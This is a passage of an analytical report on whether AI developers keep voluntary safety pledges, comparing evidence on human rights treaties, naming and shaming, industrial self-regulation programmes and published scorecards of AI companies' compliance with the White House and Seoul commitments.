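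The best evidence on whether inspections reduce torture covers many kinds of visits, not only those under the protocol. A 2016 study led by Richard Carver and Lisa Handley compared the incidence of torture in 16 countries over 30 years with the preventive measures each country had adopted. Safeguards during detention, such as prompt access to a lawyer, had the strongest association with less torture, provided police followed them. Prosecuting torturers came next, followed by independent monitoring, while complaints bodies had no measurable effect. The ranking is tentative because the study covered so few countries. But it is consistent with Lupu's argument, because a lawyer or doctor who sees a detainee early can record evidence that would otherwise disappear.

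### Would these countries have improved anyway?

The main objection to Simmons, as the legal scholar Joel Trachtman put it, is that a treaty is redundant if a state intends to improve and irrelevant if it doesn't. Simmons replies that redundancy is useful, because when a right appears in both a treaty and a constitution, more people monitor it and victims have more places to challenge a breach. She, Elkins and Ginsburg found that treaties and constitutions were each linked to better practice, and that treaties also worked through constitutions. A promise that today's government would keep anyway might also restrain a worse successor.

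That explains how a treaty could help a willing state, but it doesn't show that it did. Suppose abuse falls by 10 points in countries with effective courts and by 2 points elsewhere, regardless of ratification. Ratifiers with effective courts would improve more than other ratifiers, even though the treaty had done nothing. To credit the treaty, a researcher has to show that ratification makes a larger difference where courts are effective, for example that abuse there falls by 15 points among ratifiers and by 10 among comparable states that did not ratify. Powell and Staton did not test whether the effect of ratification differs in this way.

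The objection also applies to the pattern Simmons found, because countries in transition are changing for many reasons at once. Simmons acknowledges that a treaty's effect is harder to isolate when most governments join treaties they already support.

Israel, another of her cases, avoids part of this problem because it had no change of regime. It ratified the CAT in 1991, and human rights groups went to court on behalf of Palestinian detainees. In 1999, the Supreme Court prohibited several interrogation methods, including violent shaking, but left open the possibility that an interrogator could plead necessity. The judges relied mainly on the lack of any Israeli statute authorising these methods, so the groups might have won without the convention.

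Lupu's contrast between rights is the best answer to the objection that countries that joined the ICCPR were simply becoming more liberal. If they were, their treatment of prisoners should have improved along with freedom of speech, but it did not, even though the treaty and the courts were the same. The answer is not conclusive, since a liberalising government might allow newspapers to criticise it long before it gains control of its police. Stricter reporting, which Fariss thinks has hidden progress on torture and killing, could also explain some of the contrast.

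Courts and free associations probably help treaties work, but there is stronger evidence that they restrain governments than that they need a treaty to do so.

The evidence on human rights treaties predicts that companies will be most likely to keep AI pledges when people with a stake in them can obtain evidence of a breach and take it to an authority the company must obey. Regular reports should help if informed outsiders can question them. Companies should be least likely to keep promises about internal conduct that outsiders can't see.

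## Shaming studies and experiments on broken commitments

A promise constrains a government only if someone punishes the government for breaking it. Where no court will, the remaining penalty is the disapproval of voters, allies and donors. Some researchers look for the effects of that penalty in how governments behave after critics publicly condemn them, a tactic called naming and shaming. Others run survey experiments to see whether people think worse of a practice once they learn that it breaks a promise.

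### What governments do after public criticism

Hafner-Burton (2008), *Sticks and Stones*, was the first worldwide statistical study of shaming, covering 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. It used three sources of criticism: Amnesty International's reports and press releases, articles on human rights in Newsweek and The Economist, and resolutions of the UN Commission on Human Rights, whose members were governments. Hafner-Burton counted how many of the three had criticised a country in a given year, which produced an index from 0 to 3. She then compared this index with two scores for the following year. The first measured political terror (killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment) on a scale from 0 to 8. The second measured abuses of political rights, such as rigged elections, on a scale from 0 to 6.

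She concluded that governments often improve political rights after criticism but rarely reduce terror, and sometimes increase it. The evidence for this is thin after one year, when neither score had a statistically significant relationship with the index. Amnesty's criticism alone was followed by significantly more terror, but doubling the number of its publications went with a rise of only about a hundredth of a point. The pattern is clearer after five years, when each extra source of criticism was associated with a terror score 0.21 points worse and a political rights score 0.07 points better, though the political rights result was only borderline significant.

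Hafner-Burton suggests two reasons why the scores might move in opposite directions. A leader may be able to change an election law but not control distant police officers or militias. Or he may hold the election his critics demand and then use terror to make sure he wins.

She finds both in Nigeria, which joined the civil and political rights covenant (ICCPR) in July 1993. General Sani Abacha seized power that November. His government shot protesters and in 1995 hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other campaigners. Amnesty, the Western press and the UN condemned him repeatedly. Abacha issued a book and a video blaming foreign propaganda, and he held local elections while his forces terrorised people to keep them from voting. Olusegun Obasanjo, who became president after Abacha's death, was more interested in reform. He opened investigations into past abuses and dismissed senior officers,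 but could not stop ethnic and local fighting that killed almost 1,000 people within a few months.

If broken promises carry an extra penalty, criticism should work better against states that have ratified a treaty. Hafner-Burton found no sign of this. Each extra source of criticism was followed by an improvement of 0.075 points in political rights among countries outside the ICCPR, but by almost no change among its parties. Criticised parties to the Convention against Torture (CAT) were also more likely than criticised non-parties to kill more people afterwards. This doesn't prove that ratification made criticism backfire, because ratifiers that attract wide condemnation may be unusual in ways the model leaves out. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that ratification gives critics more leverage.

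All these estimates are uncertain because critics don't choose their targets at random. In 2000, eleven countries had the worst possible terror score, but only three of them were among the ten countries that Amnesty criticised most. Those ten also included the United Kingdom and the United States. If organisations step up their criticism when they see a crisis coming, violence will rise afterwards even if the criticism has no effect.

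Hafner-Burton tried to correct for this by predicting criticism from factors that should have no direct effect on repression, including the size of a country's armed forces. Armed forces size is a doubtful choice because a government can use a large army to repress people. She advised particular caution about the corrected results for terror. She also pointed out that a criticised government may use more terror than before but less than it would have used without the criticism.

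### Local allies, foreign friends and rivals

There is evidence from Latin America that criticism reduces repression. Franklin's *Shame on You* (2008) examined 873 protests and other challenges to governments in seven countries between 1981 and 1995, and found that governments repressed later challenges less after facing human rights criticism. Hafner-Burton's regional estimates, however, showed more terror in the Americas after criticism.

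The disagreement may arise partly because Franklin looked at how a government responded to each challenge, whereas Hafner-Burton used a score for the whole year. A yearly score can get worse simply because more people protest, as Ritter argued about treaties.

Murdie and Davis (2012) studied shaming by more than 400 human rights organisations and found that it was not enough on its own to improve governments' conduct. Conduct improved where these organisations also had a presence inside the country, or where other governments, individuals and organisations added pressure. This fits Simmons's view that international commitments matter when people at home can use them. As in similar studies, the cause is uncertain, because a government that lets rights groups operate may already be more willing to reform.

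In *When Is the Pen Truly Mighty?* (2012), Hendrix and Wong argue that autocracies are more sensitive to foreign criticism than democracies or mixed regimes are. Their reasoning is that autocracies have no free press or opposition to reveal abuses at home, so people learn something new from foreign criticism. This fits poorly with the conclusion above. Hafner-Burton had found no clear difference between democracies and other states. Both theories might fit a dictatorship that tolerates a few local rights groups, but nobody would have predicted that combination from either one. Snyder (2019) judged that social science offers "at best tenuous support" for relying on shaming.

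The identity of the critic also matters. In the UN's Universal Periodic Review, governments make human rights recommendations to one another, and the state under review must say which it accepts. Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, analysed 41,066 of these recommendations and found that governments went easier on their friends. When Tunisia came up for review in 2008, more than 50 of the 64 states that spoke congratulated it on its record, and France, its former colonial ruler and a donor, avoided the subject of torture.

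States were, however, more likely to accept criticism when it came from friends. Terman and Voeten compared recommendations of similar severity on similar subjects and found that a state was 6 percentage points more likely to accept one if the critic's voting record at the UN was closer to its own by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between states). The difference was 8 points for recommendations that demanded a specific change, and states accepted 56% of those overall. States were also about 5 points more likely to accept a recommendation from a country that sold them weapons.

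States often fail to carry out the recommendations they accept. UPR Info, the organisation that compiled the data, calculated that after two and a half years states had at least partly implemented 48% of the recommendations they accepted and 19% of those they did not accept. Some of that gap must be due to selection, since governments have good reason to accept recommendations they already plan to carry out.

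Criticism from rivals is more common and less useful. In her 2023 book *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, Terman argues that it often provokes defiance. In an essay for Public Seminar, she recalls that in 2014 the US senator Ted Cruz proposed renaming the street outside China's embassy in Washington after the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo. Some people in China replied that the American embassy's address in Beijing should become "Snowden Street", after the man who leaked US surveillance secrets. Terman told UChicago News that leaders condemn rivals whether or not they care about the norm, because doing so gives them an advantage. The target can therefore dismiss the criticism as hostility, while the friends it would take seriously are mostly reluctant to criticize it.

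Shaming sometimes leads to material penalties. *The impact of human rights INGO activities on economic sanctions* (Murdie and Peksen, 2013) found that the activities of rights organisations made sanctions against repressive regimes more likely, largely because the organisations supplied information. James Lebovic and Erik Voeten found that countries condemned by the UN Commission on Human Rights later received less aid from lenders such as the World Bank, though not less direct aid from other governments overall. These penalties are for abuse, so a state that had never made a commitment could also face them.

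### Telling people that a practice breaks a treaty

To isolate the effect of the promise, a researcher needs to compare the answers of two groups of people who differ only in whether they have heard about it. A survey experiment creates these groups by giving everyone the same description of a practice and telling a random part of the sample that the practice breaks an agreement.

In a 2013 experiment, Geoffrey Wallace found that support for torturing foreign detainees fell modestly among Americans who learned that international law forbade it. But mistreating foreigners can bring retaliation from abroad, so some respondents may have been worried about the consequences rather than the broken commitment.

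To avoid this problem, Chilton (2014), in *The Influence of International Human Rights Agreements on Public Opinion*, chose a purely domestic practice, the solitary confinement of prisoners in the United States. In April 2013 he paid 1,859 people 50 cents each to complete an online survey. They all read that prisoners can spend up to 23 hours a day alone in a cell, sometimes for years, and that supporters consider this necessary for discipline and safety. One group read nothing more. A second group also read that, according to critics, the practice "violates the human rights of the prisoners". A third read instead that, according to critics, it "violates international human rights treaties that the United States has signed". Respondents then rated a proposal to end solitary confinement except in extreme cases, on a six-point scale.

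The treaty argument raised approval by a small but statistically significant amount, and the general appeal to human rights did not. Opinio Juris' *Survey Says* (2014), which discussed a draft of the study, reported that average approval among what appear to be the Republican respondents rose by 0.43 points to 3.74, a shift at the edge of statistical significance. The post called it surprising that the treaty seemed to move Republicans more than Democrats, and raised the possibility that it appealed to Republicans' respect for the rule of law.

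This is the best direct evidence that a promise adds something to a moral complaint, but it has weaknesses. One argument had a statistically significant effect and the other did not, which does not prove that the two differ in strength. Only a little over half the respondents could say afterwards which argument they had read, so many may not have taken it in, and the effect on attentive readers could be larger. The sample was also younger and more liberal than the country as a whole. Respondents answered moments after hearing about the treaty, and they heard no official reply. In a real dispute, an official would surely point out that the United States had entered reservations on exactly this point.

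Later experiments were less encouraging. In 2016, Chilton and Mila Versteeg ran another experiment on torture, telling some Americans that it violated international law and others that it violated the constitution. A bare majority of those who heard neither argument supported torture, and neither argument reduced support by a statistically significant amount. In Turkey, Kevin Cope and Charles Crabtree found that reminding people of the country's obligations under the refugee convention made them less willing to accept refugees.

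Prior opinions may explain some of this variation. In Stephen Chaudoin's trade experiment, people who already had firm views on trade reacted less to news that a policy would break an agreement than people who didn't. Few people have thought about solitary confinement, but by 2016 most Americans had heard years of argument about torture. If prior opinions do explain the difference, a treaty sways the public most on the questions people care about least, which are unlikely to decide anyone's vote. None of these experiments measured votes or any other act that would hurt a politician.

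### Companies that contradict their own principles

Marketing researchers have asked a similar question about companies. Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz published three experiments in 2009 on what they called corporate hypocrisy, the belief that a company claims to be something it is not. Participants read a company's statement about its social responsibility along with a report of conduct that contradicted it.

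The company seemed more hypocritical when its statement came before the bad conduct than when it came afterwards in response. In either order, the contradiction made the company seem so hypocritical that the statement could do it more harm than good. People who saw hypocrisy thought the company less responsible in general, and so liked it less. This is close to the penalty that tying hands requires, since the same conduct does more damage to a company that had promised better.

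Wagner, Lutz and Weitz also found that a company could reduce the damage by adjusting how abstract its statement was, or by inoculation, which means warning people beforehand that it might sometimes fall short. A 2017 study of individuals by Jillian Jordan and colleagues suggests why a warning might work. Participants disliked people who condemned a wrong and secretly committed it, but not those who admitted committing it. They objected more to the false impression of virtue than to the inconsistency. A promise with an open exception gives less of a false impression, but it also binds the company less.

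People who think less of a company may still buy from it. Shoppers do sometimes act on ethical information. In an experiment in American grocery stores, Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira found that sales of two popular coffees rose by almost 10% when they carried a Fair Trade label. But switching to another coffee on the same shelf is easy, and the label advertised a standard that the product met. The result doesn't show that customers would abandon a product they depend on because its maker had broken a promise.

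No published experiment appears to have tested how people react when an AI developer breaks a safety promise. Chilton's design would suit the question well. All participants could read that a company had released a model without a certain safety test, and half could also read that it had publicly promised to run the test. The difference between the two groups' reactions would measure the effect of breaking the promise. Public ratings of AI companies cannot measure this effect because they do not separate disapproval of a company's conduct from disapproval of its broken promise.

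The evidence on shaming predicts that a company criticized for breaking an AI pledge will suffer some damage to its reputation but will seldom change its conduct unless customers, employees or governments it depends on also pressure it. Criticized companies will probably first improve what is cheap and visible, such as published policies, and may leave costlier practices unchanged.

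## Whether findings about states carry over to companies

Companies were making voluntary promises about safety and pollution decades before the first frontier AI models. Researchers have studied several of these promises much as they have studied human rights treaties, following members and non-members over time and trying to correct for the fact that companies chose whether to join. The results help show whether companies keep unenforced promises better than states do. But AI developers also differ from states in ways that researchers cannot fully test by studying older industries, above all in how far a developer may fall behind its rivals if it holds back.

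### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes that every member had to adopt. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress. A scheme to save office paper could meet the duty to keep reducing waste. The association could expel a company for ignoring the codes, but it did not do so in the programme's first decade.

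King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. Using legally required reports of toxic releases, they weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level predicted from its size and line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary program. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant once the model accounted for lasting differences between companies. Hathaway's result on the torture convention was just as fragile. The study found no evidence that Responsible Care reduced its members' pollution, and only weak evidence that it slowed their improvement.

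Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry nearly halved in those years, and non-members improved faster than members after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would hide a real benefit.

Later work corrected more carefully for selection. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) predicted each company's membership from facts that should not directly affect pollution at a given plant, such as the characteristics of the company's other plants. Across 3,278 plants, they estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership reduced accidents by about three a year per 100 plants, or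 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a reduction of only 0.66 a year per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

Both findings could be true, because an explosion wrecks a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. A company may therefore keep the part of a promise that protects it and neglect the rest.

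From 2005 the association required every member to pass an audit by an accredited outside firm, but this apparently changed little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no detectable average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. According to a draft of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), certification required a company to have a system for managing pollution but set no level of emissions for it to reach, which is a likely reason for these results.

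### The UN Global Compact and programmes with inspectors behind them

The United Nations Global Compact, launched in 2000, is the closest thing to a human rights treaty for companies. Its ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption come from agreements between states. A company joins by having its chief executive sign a letter of support. It must then report on its progress each year, but nobody verifies the reports. For most of the Compact's first decade, a company could go four years without filing a report before it lost its membership.

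*“Bluewashing” the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash 2014) studied 2,950 large American companies from 2000 to 2010, including 42 members of the UN Global Compact. It used ratings that list each company's "strengths", such as a recycling programme or a human rights policy, separately from its "concerns", such as hazardous waste or labour abuses by its suppliers. After joining, members gained 1.45 standard deviations in strengths relative to non-members, but their concerns also grew, by 0.71. When Berliner and Prakash matched each member with five companies of similar size and profit, the increases shrank to 0.96 and 0.49.

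Berliner and Prakash read this as strategic shirking, in which companies take the cheap steps and avoid the expensive ones. Earlier research had found that ratings of environmental concerns tracked real pollution while ratings of strengths did not, which supports their reading of the ratings. However, joining might attract scrutiny that brings old problems to light, a difficulty Goodman and Jinks also raised about treaties. A further model showed no sign that members' concerns received closer scrutiny, but with 42 members this is only modest reassurance.

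A study can easily overestimate the effect of a promise, as a US government programme from the 1990s shows. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency launched the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Cuts were measured from 1988, so companies could count reductions they had made before the agency asked. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon corrected for selection and found in 1999 that the programme had significantly reduced pollution. But according to Innes and Sam's *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (2008), Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna argued in 2007 that the effect disappeared once the model accounted for changes over time. Chilton and Posner raised much the same objection to the treaty evidence.

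The best result for a voluntary programme comes from ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a facility's effect on the environment. Setting up the required system and having it audited externally costs between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility, and the certificate must be renewed every year. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash examined 3,709 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, 151 of them certified. They estimated that certification reduced the time a facility spent violating air pollution rules by about 25 days a year.

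Most of that estimate depends on their correction for selection, because the averages they report differ by only about a percentage point. Certified facilities were in violation 11.4% of the time, and other facilities 12.5%. They do not claim that the standard would work where the law was weaker.

Responsible Care modelled its audits on ISO 14001, yet only ISO 14001 seems to have helped. One difference is that facilities sought ISO certification themselves, while the chemical association imposed audits on all its members. The studies also measured different outcomes, rule violations for ISO 14001 and emissions for Responsible Care. A management system can fairly easily stop a plant from breaking a rule through ignorance, but cutting emissions may require new equipment.

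Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined the role of the law more directly in a 2010 study of American facilities that had promised to look for and report their own violations. Facilities were more likely to follow through where regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to follow through if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions or already had a poor record. This suggests that continuing inspection helps more than pressure at the time of signing, which is relevant to AI pledges because some governments are now writing parts of them into law.

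Companies in these programmes behaved much like states that ratify treaties, and do not seem to have been more reliable signers. Many joined with poor records, the average effect of joining was small or absent, and the more convincing improvements came where someone with legal power was already monitoring them.

### How AI developers differ from states

Unlike a state bound by a treaty, an AI developer can rewrite its own safety framework to change what counts as keeping its promise. Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous abilities. If it raises the limit to 70, it can release a model that scores 60 without breaking the promise. This freedom narrows the gap between the current promise and the company's conduct, but it also limits how much the promise can change that conduct. Observers measuring effectiveness should therefore compare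 conduct with the earlier text too. An advantage of letting a developer write its own framework is that it knows its systems and can set duties specific enough for its staff to carry out.

About twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments, and this small number affects what researchers can learn more than it affects how the companies behave. If 12 of 20 signers and 4 of 10 comparable non-signers adopted a safety practice, the difference would be 20 percentage points. But a rough 95% confidence interval would run from −17 to 57, so the pledge could have helped a great deal or done harm. Berliner and Prakash had only 42 members to study, but they could compare them with almost 3,000 other companies. Hardly any frontier model developers have stayed out of every pledge, so researchers will have to rely more on tracing individual decisions, for instance by checking whether a company changed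 its testing schedule soon after it signed.

Employees will probably narrow the gap between what a company pledges and what it does. An AI researcher who objects to a skipped test can often move to a competitor, an option that a police officer who objects to torture doesn't have. Researchers also know about tests that outsiders don't, so they can supply the kind of evidence that Lupu found missing in torture cases. But if the most worried employees leave quietly, those who remain may object less, and the gap could widen. Threatening to leave works best while the company still wants to keep the person, and leaving helps outsiders only if the person is free to explain why.

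Investors and customers can react within days, much faster than voters can remove a government. Their effect on the gap between pledges and conduct depends on what they want. A business that stores confidential files with an AI developer has a strong reason to care about security. It has less reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon, and may prefer the developer that releases better models sooner. Investors can also reward companies for signing a pledge rather than for keeping it. King and Lenox noted that socially responsible funds were already favouring companies that adopted industry standards, although the Responsible Care data showed no evidence that members polluted less.

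The type of harm matters too. Torture recurs, so victims, lawyers and doctors can build a record of it. The worst harms that AI pledges address may be rare and sudden. Suppose a careless developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and a careful one has half that. After ten years, the careless developer has a 90% chance of a clean record, compared with 95% for the careful one. King and Lenox set accidents aside for the same reason when they measured environmental performance. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran could study accidents only because they had data on 2,963 plants over 14 years. Observers of AI developers must mostly judge precautions instead, such as whether a company ran its tests. Companies can more easily make precautions look good, which should widen the gap.

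On the other hand, a disaster would also hurt the developer that caused it. A dictator may torture prisoners because it helps him stay in power, but a developer gains nothing from the disaster itself, only from skipping the precautions. That should make the developer more willing to keep its promise, as the chemical industry's accident record suggests. This incentive is limited, because a company can lose no more than it owns, and the harm to other people could be far larger.

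### When restraint depends on a rival

The most important difference between human rights treaties and AI safety pledges is that keeping a pledge can put a developer at a disadvantage to its competitors. A developer that spends three more months on safety tests may lose customers, staff and investment to a rival that releases its model first, whereas Chile did not fall behind Argentina by ending torture. A developer may therefore sincerely want to keep its pledge and still break it for fear of what another company will do.

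A game between two companies, A and B, with invented payoffs illustrates the problem. Each has promised to finish safety tests before releasing its next model, and each can keep the promise or rush. The first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 1, 12 |
| A rushes | 12, 1 | 5, 5 |

If B waits, A gets 12 by rushing and 10 by waiting. If B rushes, A gets 5 by rushing and 1 by waiting. A therefore does better to rush whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this situation, called a prisoner's dilemma, they end up with 5 each, although they could have had 10 each by keeping their promises.

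Now suppose that a company that rushes expects to lose 3, perhaps because customers or a regulator will punish it.

| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 1, 9 |
| A rushes | 9, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now prefers to hold back if B does, since 10 is more than 9, but still prefers to rush if B rushes, since 2 is more than 1. This is conditional cooperation, and it is stable for both companies to hold back or for both to rush. With these payoffs, A should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that B will. A penalty below 2 would leave both companies rushing, and one above 4 would make each hold back regardless of the other. Between those values, the result depends on what each company expects its rival to do.

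In the earlier signing game, detection mattered because it exposed a cheat to punishment. Here it also reassures an honest company that it will not be the only one keeping its promise. A competitor clause makes rivals' compliance an explicit condition of the promise by letting a developer relax a safeguard if rivals do not apply it. The clause could make a company willing to promise more, but it also gives each company a reason to look for lapses by its rivals that would let it relax its own safeguards.

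Pledges are harder to sustain when more companies are involved. If each of five rivals is 80% likely to hold back, and they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is only 33%. If one company can take most of the market by rushing, a developer might break its promise even though it thinks each rival will probably keep its own.

Repetition can make it easier for companies to hold back. Suppose the two companies face the choice in the first table with each new generation of models, and each holds back until the other rushes, after which both rush in every round. A company that rushes gains 2 at once and loses 5 in every later round. Even without an outside penalty, it does better to hold back if it values each round at more than two-sevenths, or about 29%, of the one before. This no longer holds if companies can hide that they are rushing, or if they believe an early lead will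 decide the whole contest and so place little value on later rounds.

States have faced similar problems in economic agreements. In her study of the IMF's rules on currency restrictions, Simmons found that governments were more likely to comply when other countries in their region did. Hoffman and colleagues' review found that trade and finance treaties were the most effective, which also suggests that rivals can hold one another to a promise. But while a government that responds to a broken trade promise with a tariff mainly hurts the other side's exporters, a developer that responds to a rival's skipped safety test by skipping its own increases the danger for everyone.

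Rivals may also share a reputation, as the chemical companies did after Bhopal. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one chemical company's accidents harmed other companies more after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had set up a self-regulatory body. A shared reputation gives competitors a reason to restrain one another. But King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect that reputation by improving the industry's public image without fixing the underlying problem. Antitrust law also often limits the penalties that competitors may impose on one another.

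King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Like the AI industry, it had few members, but regulation had also reduced the competition between them, and the federal nuclear regulator could punish a company that ignored its peers. The institute twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. AI developers compete much harder than the nuclear companies did, so their small number alone is a weak reason to expect the same success.

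### Whether treaties are too hopeful or too bleak a guide

The treaty record may well make AI pledges look more promising than they are. Treaties seem to help mainly where courts and campaigners can use them, and a voluntary pledge gives a court much less to apply. If unenforced treaties change little on average even though they legally bind states, a pledge that a company can edit might change even less. Companies also risk losing customers to competitors when they keep a pledge, a pressure that governments do not face when they stop torturing. Like AI pledges, Responsible Care before 2005 and the Global Compact rely on self-reporting with little or no penalty, and neither gives much reason for hope.

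The opposing argument is that the treaty record, drawn largely from dictatorships and prisons, is too bleak a guide to AI companies. Torture is an unusual kind of violation. The treaties have their worst record where rulers deliberately use abuse to keep power, but no AI developer needs a catastrophe to stay in business, and an accident would hurt the company itself. Its pledge mostly requires it to accept delay and expense. A chief executive also has more control over a few research teams than a president has over distant police stations, so inability to comply should excuse fewer breaches. The companies are few enough to watch one another, and their employees can see much of what outsiders cannot.

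How well the findings about treaties carry over to companies probably depends on the promise. They seem too pessimistic about a promise to protect model weights from theft, since a thief could hand a company's most valuable product to a rival, and not pessimistic enough about a promise to hold back a finished model while a competitor releases a similar one. But a company has good reason to guard its weights even without a pledge, so the promises that developers are most likely to keep may also change their conduct least.

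## Scorecards of AI developers' compliance

Outsiders have done most of the checking on AI pledges. Academic researchers scored the 2023 White House commitments, two nonprofits tracked the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, and a campaigning institute grades leading developers about twice a year. All three efforts depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish, whereas Hathaway's graders had reports on torture written by a foreign government.

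### Thirty yes-or-no questions about the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that made the commitments, 15 in 2023 and Apple in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase from the text, such as "advance AI safety research" or "protect children". A company got one point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it met an indicator, and zero if not. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363. The whole team settled the rest.

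OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple came last with 13%. The average was 54% in the published summary and 53% in a preprint by Wang and colleagues. The difference hardly matters, since a single indicator, the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, is worth more than three percentage points.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were closer to the commitments to begin with. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies.

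These two findings are nearly the same because the July signers are the forum's six members plus Inflection, which scored 37%. Those six are leading model developers or very large technology companies, and they had the resources to write long safety documents whether or not they had signed anything. The comparison therefore can't show that signing early or joining the forum made a company behave better.

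### Which duties companies could show they had met

The scores vary more by duty than by company. This selection from the 30 indicators shows how many companies got each point.

| What the company had to show | Companies out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
| It belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| It reports which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
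| It belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Its red-teaming covers every risk the commitment names | 2 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| It gives its trust and safety team real resources or authority | 2 |
| It has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| It supports efforts to help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The duties at the top of the table require very little. Companies advertise their models' abilities anyway, and all 16 got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by a US government institute. Most of the duties at the bottom require staff, money or access for outsiders. Berliner and Prakash found a similar pattern among members of the UN Global Compact. The last row is an exception, because explaining AI to the public is cheap and good publicity, yet no company got the point.

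Companies scored highest on watermarking and other ways of marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92%. But half of the companies made no audio or image models and got full marks for a commitment that did not apply to them. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Many of them already followed an industry standard for labelling content, and six sat on the steering committee of the coalition behind it.

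The average for protecting model weights was 17%, the lowest of the eight. Eleven companies scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best with two points out of three. (The body of the paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the average could be at most 21% if eleven companies scored zero and nobody got all three points.) Some of the companies that scored zero develop few models of their own, so they had little to protect. A duty that did not fit a company lowered its score for security, although it raised the score for watermarking.

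The commitment to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for instance by paying bounties, scored second to last, at 34%. Half of the companies showed no sign of meeting it. Undisclosed compliance is unlikely to explain the low score, because people have to know about a bounty to respond to it.

### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

The Seoul pledge is easier to check because signers promised to produce a document by the opening of the French summit on 10 February 2025. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, reported that ten of the sixteen original signers had failed to meet every part of the commitment. It gave six companies an F and Anthropic the highest grade, a B-.

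That is a stricter test than counting documents. About ten of the sixteen companies had published some kind of framework by then, if a draft from xAI counts. Meta was among those that had published one and still fell short.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of the frameworks. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 organisations that had signed by then had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The other two had partial substitutes, a summary of existing rules from IBM and a framework from Samsung for AI that runs on its devices. METR (2025) described these as "similar documents" in March 2025, so a generous count would be 14.

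Only ten of the twelve frameworks came from original signers, so the number of original signers with a framework barely changed in the ten months after the deadline. Mistral and Z.ai still had none in June 2026. Twelve is therefore the best figure for late 2026, although one of the smaller signers may have published a framework since METR's count.

The publication dates are more informative than the total. Three companies had frameworks before the Seoul summit, but Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first ones in early February 2025. Without the pledge's deadline, it is hard to explain why five companies in three countries finished at almost the same time. This is the clearest evidence in any of the scorecards that a pledge changed something, even if it only made companies write documents sooner than they otherwise would have.

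The deadline had no such effect on some of the other companies. Four joined the pledge on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025), three days before their frameworks were due. Magic had already published one, and Nvidia was on METR's list by December, but MiniMax and 01.AI still had no framework listed there ten months after the deadline.

### What the frameworks contain

A published framework may leave out the most demanding parts of the pledge. METR checked all twelve for nine common elements.

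| Element | Frameworks out of 12 |
|---|---|
| How the company will update the framework | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Timing of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
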